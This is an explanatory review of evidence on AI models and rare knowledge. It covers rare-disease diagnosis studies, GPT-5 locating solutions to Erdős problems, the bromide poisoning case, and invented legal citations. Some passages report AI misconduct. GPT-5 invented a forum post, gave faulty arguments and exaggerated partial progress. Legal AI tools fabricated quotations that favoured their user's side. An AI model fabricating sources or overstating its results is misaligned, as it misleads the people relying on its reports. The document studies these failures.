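OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study published in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2026. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI gave o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model from 2025, 376 cases that specialists had already analysed without finding an answer.

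For each patient, the researchers prepared a packet without identifying details. It gave the patient's age, gender and findings (signs, symptoms and test results) in a standard vocabulary, sometimes with a clinician's notes. A table of genetic variants showed how rare each variant was, its likely effect on a protein, its classification in the public database ClinVar, and the quality of the sequencing data for the patient and available relatives. Most packets included data from both parents.

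The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and give its evidence. At least two team members then reviewed each candidate. A case counted as diagnosed only after experts judged the variant a likely or definite cause of disease, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team told the family.

The team first tried the method on solved cases. The model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases with various rare conditions, and gave the right diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. The researchers used these cases to refine their prompts, so the scores may overstate the model's accuracy on new cases. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports that the model seemed to miss one of 20 solved cases in an early check, until the team realised it had found a second diagnosis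 the clinicians had overlooked.

Among the unsolved cases, the model's suggestions led to 18 diagnoses:

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | Cases per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 15 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 7.5 |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 21 |

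Cases in some groups were also more likely to have a single-gene cause, so the yields are weak evidence of which conditions the model had learned best. The psychosis group had only 15 cases, so its true yield could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

People outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The seven rediscoveries are still good evidence that the method works, because the model found the answers without having them in its packets.

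### What the model had to know

Deep Research can search for and read scientific literature, so this study does not measure recall alone. The variant table also supplied the names of genes to search for, which a doctor usually doesn't have when the only clues are burning feet and hair loss.

Some cases required more than looking up the variants in the table. In one early-psychosis case, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. It suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, a deletion that causes DiGeorge syndrome. The table had not listed the deletion, but genome sequencing confirmed it. DiGeorge syndrome is well documented, so the main difficulty was recognising it from faulty data.

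The model was told to propose a single genetic cause, but it sometimes proposed two. In one unusual case, variants in two familiar genes, *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*, together helped explain a patient's muscle and developmental problems better than either did alone.

Another patient, Kyra, began to lose muscle strength at nine and received a diagnosis shortly before turning 28. A variant in the gene *HSPB8* had caused a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a muscle-wasting disease. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a patient charity's figure of 60 published cases. This is good evidence that a model with search can be useful for diseases with so few published cases, although the study does not show how much information about the disease the model had already learned in training.

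### The cost of false leads

The researchers did not measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused. If the model proposed one candidate for every case and two specialists each spent half an hour reviewing it, the reviews would take 376 hours in total, or about 21 hours per diagnosis. In the sudden-death group, they would take 100 hours per diagnosis. This much work may be reasonable for a family that has waited 20 years, but a hospital would need the real figures to decide.

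The study also did not measure time saved, financial cost or changes in patients' care. ABC News reports that the model took about six to ten minutes per case, not counting the specialists' time. The study had no comparison group of specialists reanalysing the same cases without the model, and some specialists might have solved them using newer literature. OpenAI, which helped support the research, notes that other reanalysis projects have also solved a single-digit percentage of heavily reviewed cases.

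The model's confidence scores might help specialists decide which suggestions to check first. In the solved cases, the scores averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones. But averages do not show how many wrong answers had high scores, and the researchers did not treat the scores as probabilities. The reviewers could also see the scores, which might have influenced their judgement of the unsolved cases.

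### DeepRare and its tools

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) describes DeepRare, which combines language models with more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources. It accepts free text, standardised findings and genetic results, and gives a ranked list of diseases with links to evidence.

On 163 cases, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for five physicians, a difference of about 16 patients. On 168 cases that included genetic data, it scored 69.1%, while Exomiser scored 55.9%. Exomiser is an established program that compares a patient's findings, and genetic variants if available, with known disease profiles.

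When DeepRare received only standardised findings, it averaged 57.2% across the test collections, nearly 24 percentage points above the next-best method. That comparison covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the tools. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison, reporting that GPT-5 ranked the right disease first for 35.3% of 1,197 lists of findings. The cases and underlying models differ, but the gap suggests that much of DeepRare's accuracy comes from tools and retrieved information. DeepRare's result is therefore better evidence for combining a model with medical sources than for relying on the model's memory.

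Comparisons with doctors also depend on which doctors and cases a study includes. *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 152 cases from a Chinese repository. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 78.9% of the diseases, while the physicians identified 26.3%. The physicians in the DeepRare study scored twice as high as those physicians, so a model's large lead in one study may partly reflect the doctors' unfamiliarity with the diseases tested.

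### Ordinary hospital records

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on findings from ordinary hospital records. They used a language model to search the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. The result was a set of 145 patients with 120 different rare diseases. Another automated step extracted an average of 128 findings per patient from discharge summaries. The models then had to name the ten most likely rare diseases for each patient based on those findings.

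The best of the five open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, ranked 20% of the diseases first and placed 40% in its top ten. Some patients had more than one rare disease, and averaging by patient lowers the top-ten figure to 35%.

Long lists of findings make diagnosis harder because many of the findings may have nothing to do with the disease. If a disease explains 12 of a patient's findings, those 12 make up three-quarters of a list of 16 but less than a tenth of a list of 128. Some patients may also have been in hospital for another reason. If a person with a rare blood disorder came in with a broken hip, the discharge summary would mostly describe the hip.

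Models did best on patients whose findings closely matched the documented profile of their disease. Even the patients they failed on usually had at least one typical finding, but a single finding can fit more than 1,000 rare diseases, so the models could not use this evidence to rank the right disease above the others.

### Why the results differ

Models do not necessarily score well even on published case reports, which are tidier than hospital records. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, gave seven models findings from 5,213 published cases, averaging 16 findings per case. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, trailed Exomiser, which ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases.

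| Study | System | Input | Right disease first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepRare | Standardised findings, with tools | 57% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Full text of hospital records | 58% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Curated findings | 35% |
| Reese and colleagues | o1-preview | Findings from published cases | 24% |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | About 128 findings from hospital records | 20% |

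The studies used different patients, so the table cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the input. Yang and colleagues tested the input more directly. They gave their specialised model, RareSeek-R1, either the full text of 4,306 hospital records or only the findings that a program had extracted from them. The model ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases with the full text and in 19.2% with the extracted findings.

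The extracted lists leave out information such as family history, the order of symptoms and how a patient responded to treatment. This could explain much of the poor performance in MIMIC-RD. However, the full records sometimes contained genetic findings, or tests ordered by a doctor who already suspected the disease. A model would not have this information at a patient's first appointment, so 68.4% probably overstates how well it would do there.

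MIMIC-RD tested no frontier model, and a stronger model would probably do better on its patients. GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.8% of 283 full records from several hospitals, but the patients and inputs were different, so a stronger model's score on MIMIC-RD can't be inferred from that result.

A patient's resemblance to the textbook description seems to matter less when the model has the full record. Yang and colleagues grouped patients by how many of their extracted findings were typical of their disease. RareSeek-R1 placed the right disease in its top five for 78.7% of patients with at most one typical finding and 84.0% of those with more than four. The low scores on MIMIC-RD are therefore weak evidence that models cannot recognise atypical patients. They may mainly show how poorly weaker models perform when given a long list without its context.

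### Starting from a conversation

At a first appointment, a doctor usually has neither a genetic test nor a long hospital record. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) studied this stage with simulated conversations about 575 rare diseases. An expert system, which stores medical knowledge as rules written by specialists, generated symptoms for each imaginary patient. A language model then turned them into a conversation between the patient and a clinician.

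Schumacher and colleagues trained a smaller model to suggest up to five rare diseases after reading a conversation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could then draw on these suggestions when making its own list of five possible diagnoses. They call this method RareScale.

| GPT-4o's source of rare-disease suggestions | Right disease in top five | Right disease first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 28.7% |
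| A separate GPT-4o prompt | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| The specially trained model | 74.4% | 33.1% |

Most of the improvement is in the top five, which is useful at this stage because a doctor can order tests for several possibilities. Asking GPT-4o to suggest rare diseases made its final answers slightly worse. Prompting a model to think of unusual explanations may therefore help less than giving it a good list, although newer models that reason at length might make better suggestions.

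The gain may not carry over to real patients. The same expert system produced the conversations for training and testing, so the smaller model could have learned that system's particular description of each disease. The researchers also excluded diseases the expert system could rarely identify from symptoms alone. Real patients forget symptoms, mention irrelevant ones and sometimes have diseases that symptoms alone cannot distinguish.

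### Accuracy by disease rarity

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, compared accuracy on more and less common rare diseases. They took 2,000 real patient cases and gave models each patient's findings in standard terms. They called a disease ultra-rare if fewer than one person in 100,000 has it. The table shows how often each system ranked the right disease first:

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
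|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro does only moderately better than the small Llama model on the less rare diseases, but nearly five times as well on the ultra-rare ones. This fits the evidence from document counts and training experiments that larger models retain more of the long tail. The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek, because with reasoning turned on it answered only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the ones it didn't answer were harder. Today's best models are stronger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they may score higher.

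A few well-known diseases make the drop look larger. Neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes tumours to grow on nerves, makes up more than a third of the less rare cases. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. These models still did two to six times worse on ultra-rare diseases, but the gap was much smaller than in the table.

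The amount written about a disease also depends on more than how many people have it. Progeria, which makes children appear to age rapidly, is very rare but has attracted extensive research and news coverage. A model may be more accurate about progeria than about a more common disease that has received less attention.

Studies disagree about whether models' accuracy depends on how few people have a disease or on how little is written about it. Jiang and colleagues discuss an analysis of published case reports in which models were more accurate on diseases mentioned more often in PubMed, a database of medical papers, but no less accurate on less common diseases. But in their own data, about 95% of the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained when they compared diseases with similar numbers of cases in their collection, a rough substitute for how much had been written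 about them.

Neither result settles the question. The number of cases in one collection is a crude measure of what was in a model's training text, and a stricter comparison had only 13 matched pairs of diseases. Even a very rare disease has some literature if it is known only from published reports. The PubMed result fits better with what is known about how models learn facts, but nobody in these studies counted the documents in the models' actual training text.

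### When confidence can help

A doctor could use a model only when it is most confident, but this works only if the model gives enough right answers. Jiang and colleagues express the limit as:

accuracy on selected cases ≤ min(1, p / c)

Among 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases, the small Llama model would rank the right disease first for 46. If a doctor used only the model's 100 most confident answers, at most 46 of them could be right, even if its confidence scores were higher for every correct answer than for any wrong one.

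DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets about 224 of the 1,000 right, enough that its 100 most confident answers could in principle all be correct. In the test, up to about 79% of its most confident tenth were right. At that rate, about 145 of the other 900 answers, or 16%, would be correct. This is encouraging evidence that a strong model's confidence can be informative even on very rare diseases. A doctor would still have to investigate the remaining patients in other ways.

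Hiding the less confident answers could also cause harm. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system, because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. They therefore suggest showing every patient's list of possible diseases and using confidence only to mark the most reliable suggestions.

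### Doctors working with a model

A model's accuracy does not show whether doctors will make better decisions with it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which assistance from RaDaR, an open model with 32 billion parameters, raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points. RaDaR's developers trained it on 49,170 publicly available cases and 104,666 synthetic ones.

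This trial is stronger evidence of practical value than a model's test score because it measures what doctors conclude after seeing the model's suggestions. It also suggests that developers can make a fairly small model useful by training it on many rare cases. But better diagnoses in a trial do not show that patients in ordinary care will get treatment sooner.

Doctors can also follow a model when it is wrong. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that AI errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer and more uncertain. Viñas's study suggests that doctors may keep trusting an AI's judgement after new clinical information shows it is wrong. In the Boston study, a case counted as diagnosed only after a laboratory confirmed the variant, but doctors would have no comparable safeguard for a disease without a definitive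 test.

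## Reports from use, good and bad

Most people who take an unusual problem to a chatbot are not in a study, and few of their experiences become public. The best-documented reports come from patients, mathematicians and courts. They include successes and serious failures, but few test what a model has retained from text that was rare in its training data, because in most cases the relevant facts were well documented or the model looked them up.

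### Two missed conditions

Lauren Bannon, who runs a marketing business, woke in February 2024 unable to bend her little fingers properly. A specialist diagnosed a form of rheumatoid arthritis, and months later she developed severe stomach pain. According to OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), Bannon entered her symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT and asked what mimics rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and recommended an antibody test.

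Bannon's doctor hesitated because her other thyroid results were normal, but the antibody level came back at about six times normal. A neck scan then found two lumps, and a biopsy showed they were cancerous. Fox News dates the diagnosis to January 2025.

Doctors confirmed the antibodies and the cancer. But ChatGPT had not suggested cancer, and Hashimoto's is among the most common autoimmune diseases, so naming it required no knowledge from the long tail. OpenAI's account mentions no web search. Roughly one adult in ten has the antibodies. If a chatbot persuaded 1,000 people with unexplained symptoms to take the test, about 100 would test positive even if their thyroids had nothing to do with those symptoms. Some would then have neck scans, which often find lumps, and a small share of the lumps would be cancerous. The cancer had an aggressive mutation, so the suggestion may have saved Bannon's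 life even if Hashimoto's did not cause the stiff fingers.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Ben and Ashley Thompson advocate for their son Jack* (2026) describes a Tennessee boy born with many light-brown patches on his skin. ChatGPT helped his parents recognise that his symptoms needed an urgent scan, and doctors found a tumour on his optic nerves. Many such patches are a standard sign of neurofibromatosis type 1, and optic nerve tumours are a known complication of it. The disease is rare, but medical references describe this link in detail, so it appears many times in a model's training data even though a family may never have heard of it.

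### Solved problems that a website listed as open

Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered across his papers and lectures. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, started an online list of them in 2023 because, as Quanta Magazine reports, he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. By the end of October 2025, the list had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open".

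Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 the page for every open problem and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. They report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. They checked the references by hand and found them generally accurate. GPT-5 sometimes exaggerated partial progress, but they never saw it falsely report finding a solution.

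Some of the solutions were very hard to find:

- **Problem 339** comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot.
- **Problem 515** follows from a more general theorem in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and uses different vocabulary.
- **Problem 1043** was solved in a brief remark between two theorems, which even a published review of the paper had missed. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

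For problem 750, GPT-5 also supplied a missing step. The problem concerns networks of points and links, and asks whether any *m* points in a certain kind of network must include nearly *m*/2 with no links among them. GPT-5 found a paper showing that some networks of this kind always contain a slightly different structure, two groups with no links inside either group and at least (1 − ε)*m* points in total, where ε is a small number. The larger group must have at least half of these points:

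(1 − ε)m / 2 = (1/2 − ε/2)m

This is more than the (1/2 − ε)*m* that the problem asks for, so the paper gives a partial answer.

These finds are good evidence that a model with search can make little-read text useful. GPT-5 didn't need to remember the obscure papers because it knew enough ordinary mathematics to recognise when a theorem in unfamiliar words answered the question, which keyword search cannot do.

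In OpenAI's first public announcement of the finds, Kevin Weil, then its vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. He later deleted the post. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, because "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, exaggerated in the other direction by saying the model had simply scraped answers off the internet, since nobody could have copied the answer to problem 515 without first seeing that the theorem applied.

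### A proof that arrived without its source

Another episode in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* may involve recall. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about the smallest possible number of checks in a certain error-correcting code. GPT-5 first claimed that the number was about *n*, the size of the network behind the code. It gave several faulty arguments and invented a forum post in which one of the two researchers had asked the same question. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant, correct proof that the number is at least *n*/2, rounded down.

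They then worked out that this number is always enough, and learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was the same as Alon's. It may have learned the proof in training without retaining the source, or it may have worked it out again from a classical theorem. If it recalled the proof, this is an example of a model using something from a specialised paper, though two experts first had to reject its earlier wrong answers.

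Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had a smoother experience when GPT-5 took 22 seconds to prove a statement he wanted. The proof used a lemma he had not heard of, and he confirmed online that it existed. He estimated that this saved him one to three hours. The lemma is standard in its field, so this is evidence of broad knowledge more than of rare knowledge. A research student later pointed out that the condition in Gowers's question was too strict for his purpose, so the proof was correct but did not address the problem he needed to solve.

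### Bromide in place of table salt

The user's question may also have been the main problem in the most widely reported failure. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months replacing table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide he bought online. Too much bromide causes bromism, whose symptoms include paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of normal, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

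The man had found plenty of advice on eating less salt but little on removing it entirely. His question was therefore unusual, but the fact that would have protected him, that bromide can be poisonous, was not obscure. Doctors once used bromides widely as sedatives, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) describes the poisoning they caused as a long-known condition.

Missing context is a more likely explanation. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and bromine compounds disinfect hot tubs in place of chlorine. A list of chloride substitutes that includes bromide could be reasonable for cleaning a tub but dangerous for cooking. Particle.news' *Patient Develops Severe Bromism After Following ChatGPT's Salt Substitute Advice* reports that when the doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question, it again included bromide without a specific health warning.

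Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation. If he mentioned food, ChatGPT's answer failed to account for the most important word in his question; if he didn't, the answer should have included a question about what the substitute was for. They thought he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the case is weak evidence of how a current model would answer.

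### Invented authorities in court

Court filings leave a better record, because judges can compare each citation with the published law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court asked questions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

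The rarity of the relevant text cannot fully explain an error like this. When a lawyer asks for precedents to support a weak argument, there may be none. Legal writing nearly always follows such an argument with a citation, so a model that imitates it is likely to supply one anyway.

Recent filings often attribute invented quotations to real cases instead. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court listed 16 fabricated quotations in one brief. The brief attributed six of them to two decisions of the US Supreme Court, whose rulings lawyers discuss at length. One of the six was close to the Court's actual rule that a defendant can recover only the fees it would not have paid without the frivolous claim. The model may have learned the rule without retaining the exact wording.

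*United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, shows how such errors get into a brief. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing an increase in his recommended sentence based on his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

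In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious of a brief when they saw that its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority in the three passages they questioned was real, but all three quotations were invented. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld the sentence. In another case, *Anthony*, the brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

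Howe accepted responsibility. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and sent its opinion to disciplinary authorities. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The sentencing guidelines and both decisions are easy to find, so a shortage of text doesn't explain these errors well. All the errors helped Farris's side, which suggests that the tool wrote what one would expect a supporting authority to say. In an earlier experiment, models made more errors about lower-court decisions, so rarity probably contributes to some false citations. But we can't tell how many from rulings like this one.

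Search does not remove the problem. In October 2026, an English court found that a senior prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent case when she decided to continue prosecuting a child who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the false reference came from an AI answer during an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome.

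### What the court counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known database of such rulings. On November 23, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334, up from 1,455 in mid-May. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

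The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more rulings. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, recorded his total as 2,184 on October 10. He therefore added 150 cases in about six weeks. The fourth quarter had only 117, so at least 33 of the added cases must have dated from before it. Even so, if lawyers are using AI more, the error rate per filing may have fallen faster than the number of cases. Courts may also have become less likely to write about errors that no longer surprise them.

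The database covers only decisions in which a court discusses the problem, so it misses false citations that nobody noticed or that the parties quietly corrected. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people without lawyers. In Britain, such people account for 64% of the entries in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee warns that this does not show they are more error-prone than lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI.

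Cases can also be wrongly classified as AI failures. In December 2026, Nebraska's highest court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using AI to write the section containing them. The court did not determine where the citations came from, but another tracker listed the case as an AI failure, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

Estimating an error rate requires choosing the questions and counting every answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this for legal research tools that search before answering. Their 2025 article reported hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures apply only to the tools and questions tested, but unlike a list of rulings, they also account for correct answers.

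### Why published stories are a poor sample

One well-documented report can prove that something happens, and a full record of the conversation can help explain why. But such reports can't show how often it happens, because the most dramatic outcomes are the most likely to become public.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about unexplained symptoms, and it helps 300 and harms 100. If journalists report one in 100 successes and one in ten failures, readers will see three successes and ten failures. If those rates are reversed, readers will see 30 successes and one failure, even though the chatbot is equally useful in both cases.

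OpenAI collects favourable stories about its products, whereas the genome reanalysis study also reported the 358 cases in which its model led to no diagnosis. Bad outcomes get publicity too, and a single poisoning can make headlines for a year. Live Science covered the bromide case in 2025 and retold it in *Diagnostic dilemma* in 2026, and many other outlets ran the story. Psychiatric Times criticised one newspaper for sensationalising a much less dramatic journal article.

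Mathematicians have found a partial remedy. After GPT-5's finds, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began noting on the Erdős website when models had searched for a solution and failed to find one. But nobody knows how many of those problems have a published solution.

Trades and hobbies rarely keep such records. If a chatbot misidentifies a wild mushroom and someone eats it, a medical journal may report the case, but a correct identification usually goes unreported. A mechanic who gets a wrong answer about a 1950s tractor will probably try something else and tell nobody. Everyday successes and failures are least likely to become public in the same settings where practical knowledge is least likely to be written down.
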